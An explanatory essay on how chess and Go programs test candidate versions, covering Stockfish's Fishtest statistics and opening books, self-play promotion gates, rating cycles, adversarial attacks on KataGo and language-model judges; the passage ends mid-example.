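These calculations assume one attempt per idea, but Stockfish's rules allow four or five. If five variants of a worthless change are tested, there is a 23% chance that at least one passes the short gainer test, but only about a 0.3% chance that one passes both tests.

Repeated tries are much more dangerous with non-regression bounds. A simplification that weakens the engine by a full Elo point has about a 10% chance of passing both tests. If a developer submits five such variants, the chance that at least one passes both is about 43%. The limit on tries reduces this risk, but much of it remains.

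Developers can also combine changes that each failed with a positive or nearly positive score, and test them as a single change. A change worth half a point has less than a 1% chance of passing on its own, but two such changes together are worth a point, if their effects add up, and have a 9% chance.

Bundling also gives failed changes many more opportunities to pass by luck. A developer could make 190 pairs from twenty worthless changes, and the chance that at least one pair would pass both tests is about 11%. Groups of three would raise the chance to about 49%, because there are 1,140 of them. Stockfish limits a bundle to two changes and requires both to be trivial, such as a different value for a constant. A change that adds or removes an idea has to pass by itself.

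### When maintainers overrule the test

Maintainers sometimes accept changes that fail a test. In November 2025 they merged one that passed the short gainer test but failed the long one after 75,360 games, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251101-1002* (2025). The commit message also reported that the new version found a forced checkmate in 3,437 of 6,554 test positions, 100 more than the old one. Such an improvement may hardly affect the results of ordinary games.

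In August 2026 the maintainers merged a neural network trained by a different method, although it had failed the short non-regression test after 376,800 games. The network made the engine slower. It passed after 22,812 games when both versions were limited by the number of positions examined instead of by time, according to Next Chess Move. The commit message also described better performance at longer time controls. Both decisions had stated reasons, but they show that the tests' error rates don't apply to every change merged into Stockfish.

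People also decide which bounds a change gets, and their choice can affect whether it passes more than the game results do. A change that adds no Elo has a 0.06% chance of passing both gainer tests and an 81% chance of passing both non-regression tests. If developers could use non-regression bounds for everything, about 30% of the submissions in Van den Bergh's mix would pass, and roughly half of those would make Stockfish weaker.

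Stockfish's rules restrict which changes can use non-regression tests. A simplification usually has to reduce the number of lines of code or processor instructions, but that isn't enough, because shorter code can be harder to understand. Bug fixes and other special cases need approval in advance, so that these tests don't become developers' "preferred toy", in the Stockfish project's words.

Under these rules, the project merged "Simplify ttMove reduction formula", a change by the developer FauziAkram, on 17 May 2026. It passed the short non-regression test after 110,720 games, with 28,313 wins and 28,180 losses, according to the commit message in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260517-1851* (2026).

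Robert Nurnberg reverted the change two days later. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260519-1641* (2026) explains that the two test results linked in the proposal were for different versions of the code. The merged version had passed the long non-regression test but not the short one. Nurnberg also considered it a meaningful code change that should have had to pass with gainer bounds.

A larger test would not have prevented either mistake. The version mismatch was probably easier to catch, because each Fishtest test has a signature, the number of positions the program examines in a fixed benchmark. Versions that search differently almost always have different signatures, so comparing the signatures of the linked tests would normally reveal that they tested different code.

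## Stockfish's opening positions

If a chess engine played a near-copy of itself from the normal starting position, the two would keep playing nearly the same few games, and the repeats would add no evidence. Fishtest therefore starts each pair of games from a position in its opening book. The choice of book affects how many games a test needs and which changes pass.

Until August 2021 Fishtest used a balanced book, whose opening positions give both sides about equal chances. As Stockfish improved, more of these games ended in draws. In Jouni Uski's *HERT book is drawish*, Marc-O Moisan-Plante reported that in his tests from balanced positions, Stockfish 11 drew 71% of its games against itself and Stockfish 16.1 drew 94% of its own. On Fishtest the share of draws had reached about 90%.

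### Positions between a win and a draw

Michel Van den Bergh argued in 2018, in the forum thread *Drawkiller Openings Project*, that unbalanced openings are fine if each engine plays both sides and the test scores the games in pairs. With a suitable imbalance, one engine plays for a win and the other for a draw, and then they swap sides. Larry Kaufman, who worked on the rival engine Komodo, described the ideal case in *Dragon 2.6 elo so far* (2021). From a position on the border between a win and a draw, a slightly better engine might always win with White and draw with Black. It would score 75%, equivalent to a lead of about 190 Elo.

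An opening that is too unbalanced no longer helps tell the engines apart. Dann Corbit gave the example of 1. f3 e5 2. g4, after which Black mates in one move. Each engine wins its game as Black, however unequal the two are. Van den Bergh agreed that a book of such openings would be stupid.

Real books contain some positions of this kind. Uski (2025), in *Stockfish 20251130 rocks!*, posted the first 4,902 games of a match between a development version and the older Stockfish 17. The totals of wins, draws and losses make it possible to work out what happened in each kind of pair:

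| Result for the development version | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Two wins | 3 |
| A win and a draw | 770 |
| Two draws | 666 |
| A win and a loss | 829 |
| A draw and a loss | 183 |
| Two losses | 0 |

In a third of the pairs each engine won once, almost certainly because White's advantage was too large for either engine to avoid losing as Black. Nearly all the evidence comes from the 953 pairs with one draw and one decisive game, and the newer version won the decisive game in 81% of them.

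In *UHO openings contain many too imbalanced positions*, a user called PavelChess tested a recent Fishtest book by letting one copy of Stockfish examine twice as many positions per move as the other. From the first 500 openings in the book, the favoured copy won 416 games, drew 462 and lost 122. In about a quarter of the openings, it didn't win the pair of games even with this two-to-one advantage. PavelChess wanted these openings removed because they could distort test results. They favour neither version, so they mainly waste games. The developers replied that they were tracking the problem and might filter the book later, but saw no urgent need.

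### The switch of August 2021

The new book came from Stefan Pohl, a hobbyist engine tester in Berlin. His Unbalanced Human Openings (UHO) are the first moves of human games, selected by an engine's evaluation of the resulting position. In the set that Fishtest adopted, White is ahead by 0.90 to 1.19 pawns. In *New unbalanced openings are used in the SF-Framework*, Pohl (2021) expected draws to fall from around 90% of games to around 50%.

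Pohl later measured the effect with two unrelated engines, Stockfish 16 and Torch 1, which played 1,000 games from each book. *Unbalanced Human Openings 2024* reports that Stockfish won 64 games and lost 20 with a balanced book, a lead of 15 Elo. With a UHO book used on Fishtest, it won 375 and lost 155, a lead of 78 Elo. The increase in Elo exaggerates the benefit, because more decisive games also add noise. Stockfish's average advantage per game, divided by the standard deviation, was about 0.15 with the balanced book and 0.32 with the UHO book. The number of games a test needs is inversely proportional to the square of this ratio, so a test with the UHO book needs roughly a quarter as many. This calculation treats the games as independent, and scoring them in pairs should increase the saving.

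Pohl recommends opening books that produce 45% to 60% draws, because with sharper books, too many pairs of games end with one win for each engine. His own results show that the exact level matters little. In his 3,000-game matches, Stockfish's lead fell only from 80 to 75 Elo as the share of draws fell from 55% to 35%, and chance could explain the drop.

In a discussion that Pohl quotes, the developers predicted that the new book would, as a side effect, slightly favour changes that do well in sharp positions. They said nobody could foresee the result of this different "evolutionary pressure". They planned to try the new book and compare it with the old one after a few months. By then Stockfish would have adapted a little to the new book, so if the old one still separated versions better, selection could not be the reason.

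Fishtest still uses unbalanced books. In *Balanced opening lines or advantageous opening lines?* (Matovic, 2024), Pohl recounts that a Stockfish maintainer later called the switch quite successful but mentioned one case with "quite a difference" between the Elo measured on a balanced book and on UHO.

### Selection by the book

Changes accepted into Stockfish tend to suit the book of opening positions used to test them, which the project's FAQ calls *selection bias*. The changes really are that good with that book, so playing more games doesn't reduce the bias as it would the winner's curse, which comes from luck.

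The size of the effect depends on how much a change's value varies between books. Suppose each change has a general gain plus a gain specific to the testing book, both follow bell curves, and the specific part accounts for a tenth of the variance among submissions. Accepted changes then lose a tenth of their lead over the average submission when the book changes. In the mix of submissions described earlier, the average change loses 1 point and the accepted ones gain about 1.4, a lead of 2.4 points. About 0.24 points, or a sixth of the gain, would therefore disappear on another book. The tenth is only an assumption, but the example shows that a modest dependence on certain positions can account for a noticeable share of a small improvement.

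Selection bias also makes it hard to compare the books. The FAQ warns against playing the current Stockfish against an older version from each book to see which book gives the clearer result. The two versions differ by changes that passed on the current book, so that book has an unfair advantage. The FAQ notes that this bias has appeared several times.

The FAQ's remedy is to play the current version against itself with more time for one side, since nobody selected the benefit of extra time for its performance on a particular book. The FAQ suggests a time difference of about 30% and a fixed 60,000 games per book, then comparing the normalized Elo. With that many games, each estimate has a margin of error of about 3 points. A book on which the same handicap produces a 20% larger normalized Elo needs about 31% fewer games. According to the FAQ, this procedure shows that unbalanced books are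 definitely better.

### Gains on two books

*Stockfish 16 vs Stockfish 15.1* (Kaufman, 2023) compared the two versions in 1,000-game matches. Stockfish 16 gained 45 Elo over its predecessor with a UHO (Unbalanced Human Openings) book and 11.5 with a balanced one. Kaufman concluded that Elo gains are now meaningful only when reported with the details of the test.

Balanced books shrink every difference between strong engines, because most games end in draws whichever engine is better, so the smaller gain there doesn't show that three quarters of Stockfish's gain was overfitting. The lead on UHO books was about four times the balanced lead in Kaufman's matches between Stockfish versions, and about five times in Pohl's matches between Stockfish and Torch. If Stockfish's progress had been largely peculiar to unbalanced positions, the ratio should have been larger between its own versions than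 against Torch. This is weak evidence against a very large bias, and it doesn't exclude a moderate one, since each balanced result has a margin of error of about 6 Elo and Torch's developers may also have tested on unbalanced books. The handicap test could help here too. If extra time is worth four times as many Elo points on UHO books as on balanced ones, a new version's gain should shrink by about the same factor on balanced books, and any further loss would suggest selection.

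A later pair of figures is harder to interpret. In January 2026 Stockfish announced that version 18 was up to 46 Elo stronger than version 17. The hobbyist rating list SCCT (2026), which used openings its author calls strong, put the two versions 3 points apart, with an error of 5 points on each rating. Compressing the 46-point gap by a factor of four or five would leave about 10 points, which is at the edge of what those errors allow.

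In *The trouble with UHO* (Kappe, 2022), Kaufman said that the same engine usually comes out ahead with both UHO and balanced openings, though not always. He expected search improvements to help regardless of the book. A neural network could do better with one book than the other, depending on the positions in its training data.

### Why the gains don't add up

In 2019 Uri Blass added up Fishtest's estimates of how much each accepted change had gained in long games. The totals were 21 Elo for December 2018 and another 21 for January 2019. But in 40,000-game matches in June 2019, after several more months of accepted changes, Stockfish was only 23 to 24 Elo ahead of version 10, the release from which he had started counting. Blass blamed testing several changes at once against the same version, since two changes that each help may not help together.

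In the same thread, *Stockfish patches* (2019), Van den Bergh explained this as a selection effect. Fishtest's estimates are right on average over all tests, but Blass had counted only the changes that passed. Correcting for this requires knowing how good submissions usually are. The bell curve described earlier, with its mean of −1 Elo, was based on about 6,000 changes, and its standard deviation was more precisely 1.1 Elo.

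With those figures, suppose a change measures +3 Elo after about 25,000 long games, when the standard error is also about 1.1. The measurement and the prior knowledge then get equal weight, so the best estimate of the true gain is halfway between +3 and −1, or +1 Elo, and the other two thirds of the measured gain would be luck. This alone can explain a large gap between the sum and the match result, even if the changes don't interfere with one another. Research loops that keep whichever language model scores best inflate their measured gains in the same way.

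Blass wanted Fishtest to play another 40,000 games after each accepted change, enough to measure that change's value to within about 2 Elo. Van den Bergh replied that measuring individual changes had never been the goal, and that the project would rather use those games to test more ideas or to run tests with narrower bounds.

### Long matches against a release

The Stockfish project measures changes in batches by playing the current version against a fixed release. It calls these matches *regression tests*, although they mainly track progress, according to the project's FAQ. In August 2020 each match had 40,000 games, played at 60 seconds per side on one processor core or 30 seconds on eight, according to the Chessprogramming Wiki. By 2025 each had 60,000 games, enough for a margin of error of 1.3 Elo.

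A match has a fixed length and uses new games, so the luck that helped individual changes pass does not affect the result. It also measures the combined effect of the changes, including small losses from simplifications and any interference between changes. Such a match exposed the five changes that the project removed in January 2020, and another match after the removal was neutral, according to Next Chess Move.

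The removal tests suggest that the effects of small, independent changes do add up, an assumption Deberger questioned after the episode. In long games, removing the changes one at a time gained 0.7, 2.2, 0.8, 1.5 and 0.1 Elo, or 5.3 in total. Removing all five together gained 5.1. The combined figure has a margin of error of about 4 Elo, and all these estimates come from tests that passed, so the close agreement is partly luck. Still, five changes that were each slightly harmful would explain the result, even if they didn't interfere with one another.

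A regression match can also fail to detect small gains. In *Stockfish 5 months progress?* (2025), Uski compared the development version of 30 August with the release of 30 March. Of 400 games, the newer version won 99, lost 100 and drew 201. Blass objected that 400 games were too few. Their margin of error is about 14 Elo. Uski had better evidence from the project's 60,000-game match and from 20,000 games played by Next Chess Move, which also showed no progress.

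Changes had continued to pass during those months. One in May gained an estimated 1.2 Elo in 177,720 long games, according to the forum thread *Stockfish*. Another passed in August after 187,956 long games with a gain of about 1.0 Elo, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250830-1305* (2025). But progress between two dates is measured as the difference between two regression results, each with its own error, so a total gain of nearly 2 Elo could easily go unnoticed, and progress had slowed to that level or less.

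Then, in about a month, the lead over Stockfish 17 rose from 32 to 45 Elo on one core and from 29 to 40 on eight. Pohl attributed this to a network with new inputs describing which pieces are under threat, and to a change in memory use that speeds up several copies running on one machine. Uski pointed out that the memory change had gained nothing in Next Chess Move's games, but Pohl answered that he expected the benefit on a single thread, which those games don't use. The jump suggests that the summer's stall came from a shortage of good ideas, since Fishtest could still detect a large improvement.

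However, regression matches may now be a weaker check on the book. According to a post in the Lichess forum thread *ELO rating*, the project stopped playing them from balanced books in June 2023 because decisive games had become too rare. If the matches now use the same kind of positions as the tests, they can reveal changes that passed by luck but not a general bias toward unbalanced positions.

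### Large books and rival engines

Stockfish is unlikely to have overfitted to individual positions. The opening book introduced around version 16.1 comes from games on the website Lichess and is ten times larger than the previous one, according to Stockfish's release announcement, so a change that helps in only a few of its positions would hardly affect a test. But the positions are still unbalanced, and the project selects heavily among changes. For version 15 it tested nearly 13,000 and kept 200, according to Stockfish. Even a slight preference for changes that suit unbalanced positions could build up over hundreds of accepted changes.

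Stockfish's success against other engines is evidence that most of its strength is general, though some of the contests use openings similar to those used to test it. The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) says it uses a new opening book for each season's final, but Chessdom reported that the 50 openings for season 28 came partly from Pohl's UHO. Pohl says his matches between Stockfish versions use a UHO set that Fishtest once used.

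The rating list CCRL, which uses more balanced openings, is a better check. In April 2025 Stockfish 17.1 led Torch by 14 points there, compared with 54 on Pohl's list. Both figures appear in the thread *Strategies for Testing with UHO Openings and Bullet Time Controls* (2025), where the programmer Andrew Grant warned that the lists differ in more than their openings. For example, they had tested different versions of Torch, and they calculate ratings differently. The 14-point lead was also smaller than the CCRL rating's margin of error, which was 17 points. Even a clear lead over rivals can't establish that the latest few changes help outside the testing book, because an engine could have built that lead years earlier.

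Peter Berger proposed a more direct check in Matovic's thread. He argued that most people who use engines care about games that begin from equal positions, so testers should keep those positions and have leading engines play weaker ones that still lose from them. Berger admitted that choosing the opponents would take a lot of work. The post in *ELO rating* estimated that, at three minutes per move, an opponent would have to be more than 200 Elo below the top to lose to Stockfish even occasionally.

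## Go programs and cycles of who beats whom

People write Stockfish's changes, and Fishtest can play hundreds of thousands of games to test one change. Programs that learn by *self-play*, or playing against themselves, produce candidates much faster, and their developers have disagreed about whether to test each one. Several of these programs play Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture groups that have no adjacent empty points. One of them, KataGo, became far stronger than any human but still lost to opponents that amateurs can beat.

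### AlphaGo Zero's gate

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned Go entirely from self-play. The best neural network so far played the training games, and a newer network learned from them. After every 1,000 training steps, the newer network played 400 games against the best one. If it won more than 55%, it took over playing the training games. DeepMind set the threshold above 50% so that a network would seldom pass by luck alone.

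A network needs at least 221 wins to pass. An equally strong network wins 200 on average, with a standard deviation of 10, so it passes about 2% of the time. A network with a true win rate of 55%, a lead of 35 Elo, passes about half the time. One with a true win rate of 52% passes only about 11% of the time, though its lead of 14 Elo would be a substantial gain for Stockfish.

But a rejection did AlphaGo Zero little harm, because training continued from the newest weights whether or not they had passed. The gate decided only which network played the training games. Small improvements therefore stayed in the newest network and could accumulate until it passed. By contrast, when Fishtest rejects a small improvement, Stockfish loses it unless somebody submits it again.

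### Training without a gate

DeepMind dropped the gate in AlphaZero, the successor that also learned chess and shogi. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a single network that learns continually and always plays its training games with the latest weights. AlphaZero beat a version of AlphaGo Zero with three days of training by 60 games to 40. This shows that a program can reach that level without a gate, but it doesn't measure the gate's effect, because the programs also differed in other ways. For example, only AlphaGo Zero used the symmetry of the Go board in training.

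Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project that applied AlphaZero's method to chess, started with a 55% gate. In March 2018, *Promoting up to -50 ELO matches now* (Linscott, 2018) announced that the project would promote any network that measured no more than 50 Elo below the incumbent. Linscott called this basically "always-promote", with a safeguard against large regressions. The user jkiliani explained that a network learns faster if it soon plays the moves it has just learned. This can help it escape a local optimum, a state that every small change makes worse. A network with a serious bug would still fail.

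Other users worried that the losses would add up. The gate had recently passed three networks with measured losses of 46, 28 and 18 points, 92 in total, but had rejected another for losing 56. Lyudmil Antonov pointed to three dips in the project's progress graph, which together had set the project back by about 30 networks.

Michel Van den Bergh replied that the graph could not settle the matter because it added up results from the same matches that decided promotion, which made it subject to the winner's curse. If all networks were equally strong and the project promoted those that scored above 50% in 500 games, each promotion would add about 12 Elo to the graph. The old 55% gate would have inflated the graph even more and the new gate hardly at all, so progress would have seemed to slow when the gate changed, even if it hadn't.

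The matches also used only a few openings, which changed as the network learned, so adding their results together didn't give accurate rating differences. On the graph, network 92 was 130 points below network 83, but in a direct match it came out 20 points ahead.

In the first main run of KataGo, an open-source Go program, a candidate had to win at least 100 of 200 games against the incumbent to be promoted (Wu, 2019, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*). The run produced a candidate about every million training samples, or nearly a thousand in 19 days. Testing each one with 160,000 games, Stockfish's average per test, would have taken about 38 times as many games as the 4.2 million that KataGo played for training. The 200-game tests needed only two of the run's 28 graphics processors (GPUs). Another run, on about 46 GPUs, also used two for testing, according to KataGo's project page.

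The table gives each gate's chance of promoting a network, depending on the network's true win rate against the incumbent. It ignores draws and assumes 500 games per match for Leela Chess Zero.

| True win rate | AlphaGo Zero | KataGo | Leela Chess Zero from March 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | under 0.01% | 0.3% | 9% |
| 45% | under 0.01% | 9% | 83% |
| 50% | 2% | 53% | over 99.9% |
| 52% | 11% | 74% | over 99.9% |
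| 55% | 48% | 93% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 98% | over 99% | over 99.9% |

KataGo's developers later made the gate optional. KataGo's *Selfplay Training* states that training works "perfectly fine without it" and that skipping the gate saves computing power, but that a gate can help with debugging at first. Minigo, another open-source Go program, had no gate from the start. *Results*, its log of training runs, lists "No evaluation of new networks" among the settings of the first run in November 2017. Leela Zero, the Go project that came before Leela Chess Zero, kept its 55% gate.

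None of these accounts compares two runs that differ only in the gate, so they don't show how much strength a gate adds or removes. The argument for a loose gate is still fairly convincing, because promotion during training is temporary. The next round of training can correct a weak network, which in the meantime only plays somewhat worse training games. Van den Bergh similarly said that strict limits work extremely well for Stockfish, but that a network that has become weaker may still improve with more training. Dorus Peelen, another participant in Linscott's thread, added that a project can let almost every network play training games and still use a stricter test to choose its best one. A public release is more like choosing the best network, since users get the model as it is.

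### Cycles and Elo ratings

All these gates compare the candidate only with the incumbent. The result is a good guide to general strength if strength is *transitive*, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. *Intransitivity* is a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives a real example from Go, with the older program Zen and two partial versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's first Go program. One version used only the *value network*, which estimates who is winning, and the other used only the *policy network*, which suggests moves. Each row of the table gives a program's win rate against the others.

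| | Value version | Policy version | Zen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version | – | 70% | 40% |
| Policy version | 30% | – | 100% |
| Zen | 60% | 0% | – |

Suppose a developer started with Zen and used AlphaGo Zero's gate to choose among these three programs. The policy version would replace Zen, the value version would replace the policy version, and Zen would then replace the value version. The developer would be back at the start, even though each new program clearly beat the one it replaced. If these are the true win rates, each promotion has at least a 98% chance of happening.

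Testing every candidate against one fixed opponent would prevent cycles, but the result would then depend on the choice of opponent. The policy version scores 100% against Zen and the value version only 40%, yet the policy version loses 70% of its games against the value version.

Elo ratings cannot represent a cycle, because each player has only one number. If A is the favourite against B, and B is the favourite against C, then A's rating is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's. A's rating is therefore higher than C's, which makes A the favourite against C as well.

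The exact condition is easiest to see with odds. Under Elo, a difference of d points gives odds of 10^(d/400) to 1. Differences add, so odds multiply:

odds(A over C) = odds(A over B) × odds(B over C).

Under Elo, the odds that A beats B, that B beats C and that C beats A must multiply to exactly 1. In a cycle, all three odds are greater than 1, so their product is too. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that Elo ratings can reproduce a table of win rates if and only if this product is 1 for every group of three players. They fitted ratings to eight Go programs, including the three above. The ratings gave the policy version a 59% chance of beating the value version, and the value version a 58% chance of beating Zen, but in both pairings the other program won more often.

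Their solution gives each player more numbers. In the simplest version, player i has a rating r and two further numbers, a and b. The predicted log-odds of i beating j, with ratings in suitable units, are

r_i − r_j + (a_i b_j − b_i a_j).

The last term changes sign when the players swap places, and it can favour each player in a cycle over the next. With this term, the model predicted the right favourite in all three pairings. It predicted a 46% win rate for the value version against Zen, close to the actual 40%.

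Elo can also fail when there is no cycle. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, Elo predicts that A beats C 84% of the time. If the true figure is 75%, the players are still in the right order but their ratings are wrong. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real-world games are usually like this, transitive but not additive. That would matter little for promotion gates, which need only the right order, but adding up the measured gains of successive versions could give a misleading total.

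### Cycles among strong players

Cycles are a problem for training as well as for testing. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, a program that keeps learning to beat its latest version can repeat the same strategies without improving overall. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) presents a mathematical framework for such games and an algorithm that trains a population of players with different strategies.

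How much this matters for strong programs depends on whether cycles disappear as play improves. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that cycles mostly do. They picture a game's strategies as a spinning top, where height is strength and the width at each height is the variety of strategies that beat one another in cycles. The top is widest in the middle and narrows towards the highest level. They prove that long cycles exist in a large class of games, and they found the spinning-top shape in all nine real games they examined.

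One way to measure the width is to find a mixture of players that no single player beats on average. Researchers set aside the players in that mixture as the first layer, then repeat this with the rest. A layer with many players indicates many cycles at that level. *JiangJun* (2023) applied this method to more than 10,000 online games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess, and found the largest layers at middle ratings. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the same overall shape in chess, whether it measured strength by Elo or by win rate.

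If the picture is right, a gate that compares two very strong programs should rarely encounter a cycle. But the evidence from xiangqi comes from players trying to win ordinary games against whoever they met, so it is of little use for predicting how a program would fare against an opponent built specifically to beat it.

### The attacks on KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) built such opponents for KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Each *adversary* is a neural network that started from random weights and learned by playing a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. The attack could run that network on any position but did not use its weights directly.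 Training began against older, weaker versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the adversary started to win.

The first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. Training the adversary took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. After KataGo was given a rule that stopped it from passing too soon, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

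A second adversary, trained against the patched program with about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, found a much deeper weakness. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

The second adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 *visits* per move, a measure of how much KataGo looks ahead. The researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans at that setting. KataGo did better when it looked further ahead, but it still lost 72% of 50 games with ten million visits per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer.

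Both adversaries lose to human amateurs. The results form a cycle in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats the amateur, and the amateur beats the adversary. On the Elo scale, a 97.3% win rate corresponds to a lead of more than 600 points, so Elo would rank the adversary far above every human player.

Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the second adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman programs. These rates are low, but an adversary that loses to amateurs should win almost no games against such programs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the adversary's games and used it without computer help to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90% of the time.

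### What a match against the predecessor misses

A promotion match between two versions of KataGo would not reveal this weakness. Neither version has learned that large rings are dangerous, so neither plays to make its opponent build one. If a ring does appear, both versions misjudge it, and the mistake is about as likely to help one as the other. The match measures average results in games between the two versions, and those games seldom produce large rings.

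Playing more games would hardly help. Suppose a new version has learned to handle rings, and that a decisive ring appears in one game in 10,000 between it and its predecessor. Even if the new version wins all of these games instead of half, its overall score rises by only 0.005 percentage points. That gain would reach twice its standard error only after about 400 million games.

A new version that repairs a serious weakness can still fail a match against its predecessor. Wang and colleagues patched KataGo to stop it from passing too early, and an opponent that had won 99.9% of its games against the original won none against the patched version. But the patched version won only 456 of 1,000 games against the original without lookahead, and 461 of 1,000 with 2,048 visits. A version that wins 46% of its games has only about a 14% chance of passing KataGo's own gate of 100 wins in 200 games,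 and almost no chance of passing AlphaGo Zero's.

Keeping an old adversary in the promotion test only partly solves the problem. An adversary that had learned to beat an early version of KataGo did poorly against later versions, and the final adversary did poorly against the early version. A new version can therefore pass a test against an old adversary because its weakness has changed, and still be vulnerable to a new adversary.

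### Defences against new attackers

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the self-play games from positions with dangerous rings. By May 2023 the original adversary almost never won. Wang and colleagues then gave it about 50% more training, against the newer versions, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence further and added two more. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of network, which mainly processes neighbouring points together, with a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

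| Defence | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, 2022 | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| More such positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, last attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
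| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The "gift" attack was new. It gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, in a position where the rule against repeating earlier positions stops KataGo from taking a stone back.

In the nine-round defence, each version of KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the attacker it was training on, and it usually beat all the earlier attackers too. A gate made up of those attackers would have promoted every version. But the new attacker beat the final version 81% of the time, after training with less than 5% of the computing used for that version. The new attacker's rings differed from the earlier ones in ways that human players find unimportant.

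The defences did make attacks harder. The same new attacker won only 4% of its games when the final version had 4,096 visits, and more training did not help. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might work. But their results suggest that searching each candidate for new weaknesses is a better test than replaying old ones. Training a new attacker usually took a small fraction of the compute used to train the defended program, so such a search is practical for an important release, though hardly for every checkpoint.

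Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes these failures, because playing only against itself gives a program little incentive to explore unusual positions. The vision transformer also failed, which suggests that the type of network is not the cause.

### Leagues and pools of opponents

If self-play is the cause, training against a wider range of opponents might help. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, trained in a *league*. Its main players faced past versions of themselves and *exploiters*, which were trained to find the main players' weaknesses. Wang and colleagues suggest that such training may be more robust than self-play, though it takes more computing. In Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds, which resemble a league with a single exploiter, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders.

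Chess programmers use a version of the same idea that takes less computation, the *gauntlet*, in which a candidate plays a pool of other engines. In *Stockfish testing*, Uski asked whether Stockfish's developers had considered using one. Joona Kiiski, one of the developers, answered that he had never seen a change that did well in self-play but failed against other opponents. He added that a change affects Elo about twice as much in self-play as against other engines, so a gauntlet would need four times as many games for the same resolution.

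Suppose a self-play test needs N games. In a gauntlet, the candidate needs 4N because the difference is smaller, and that is enough if the developers already know the incumbent's score against the pool very accurately. If they have to measure both versions, the errors of the two scores combine, so each version needs 8N games, or 16N in total. A gauntlet would take between 640,000 and 2.6 million games to replace a Stockfish test of 160,000.

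In the same thread, Uri Blass wrote that he had never seen a cycle in self-play tests and asked whether anybody knew of a statistically significant one in computer chess. The thread contains no example. This is reasonable evidence that cycles are not a practical problem for Stockfish's small changes, but it is weaker than it seems, because confirming a cycle among three versions two Elo apart would take three very long matches, including one between versions that developers would normally have no reason to compare. The versions also all descend from the same program, so they are likely to share weaknesses, as KataGo's do.

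Gauntlets can also pass a harmful change because the tester underestimated an earlier gain, a problem that self-play avoids. Grant gives an example in *SPRT when not used for self testing*, using his own engine, Ethereal. Suppose Ethereal is 50 Elo weaker than the pool's average. Grant runs a sequential test with bounds of −50 and −45, and a change passes, so he assumes a gain of 5 points and raises the bounds to −45 and −40. But the change may have gained 30 points, which would put Ethereal only 20 points below the pool. If the next change loses 10 points, Ethereal will be 30 below, still 10 points above the upper bound, and the harmful change will almost certainly pass.

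In self-play the incumbent is the opponent, so the standard rises automatically with each promotion. With fixed opponents, developers have to raise it themselves, which requires knowing how good the incumbent is. Kai Laskos suggested stopping each test once the gain reaches three standard errors and using the measured strength as the next baseline. Because of the winner's curse, that baseline will usually be a little too high, so the next change will face a somewhat stricter test than intended. Measuring the incumbent again with new games avoids both errors but requires more games. A gate that requires language models to reach a fixed benchmark score has the flaw Grant describes, because a worse successor can pass once the incumbent is well above the required score.

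A program's Elo rating also depends on which opponents are in the pool. Balduzzi and colleagues (2018) point out that adding copies of an opponent can raise the rating of any program that beats it. They propose *Nash averaging*, which weights opponents so that extra copies make no difference. Developers then don't have to decide which engines are too similar to count separately.

### Language models as judges

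Developers of language models often have no score like the result of a game. They may instead ask a judge, usually another language model, whether the candidate's answer or the incumbent's is better. *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) proves that a gate based on such comparisons can promote models in a cycle forever, even if the judge makes no random errors.

Their argument rests on an old puzzle about voting, the Condorcet paradox. Suppose a judge compares answers on accuracy, clarity and brevity, and prefers whichever is better on two of the three. Three versions of a system rank as follows:

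| | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Version B | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Version C | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |

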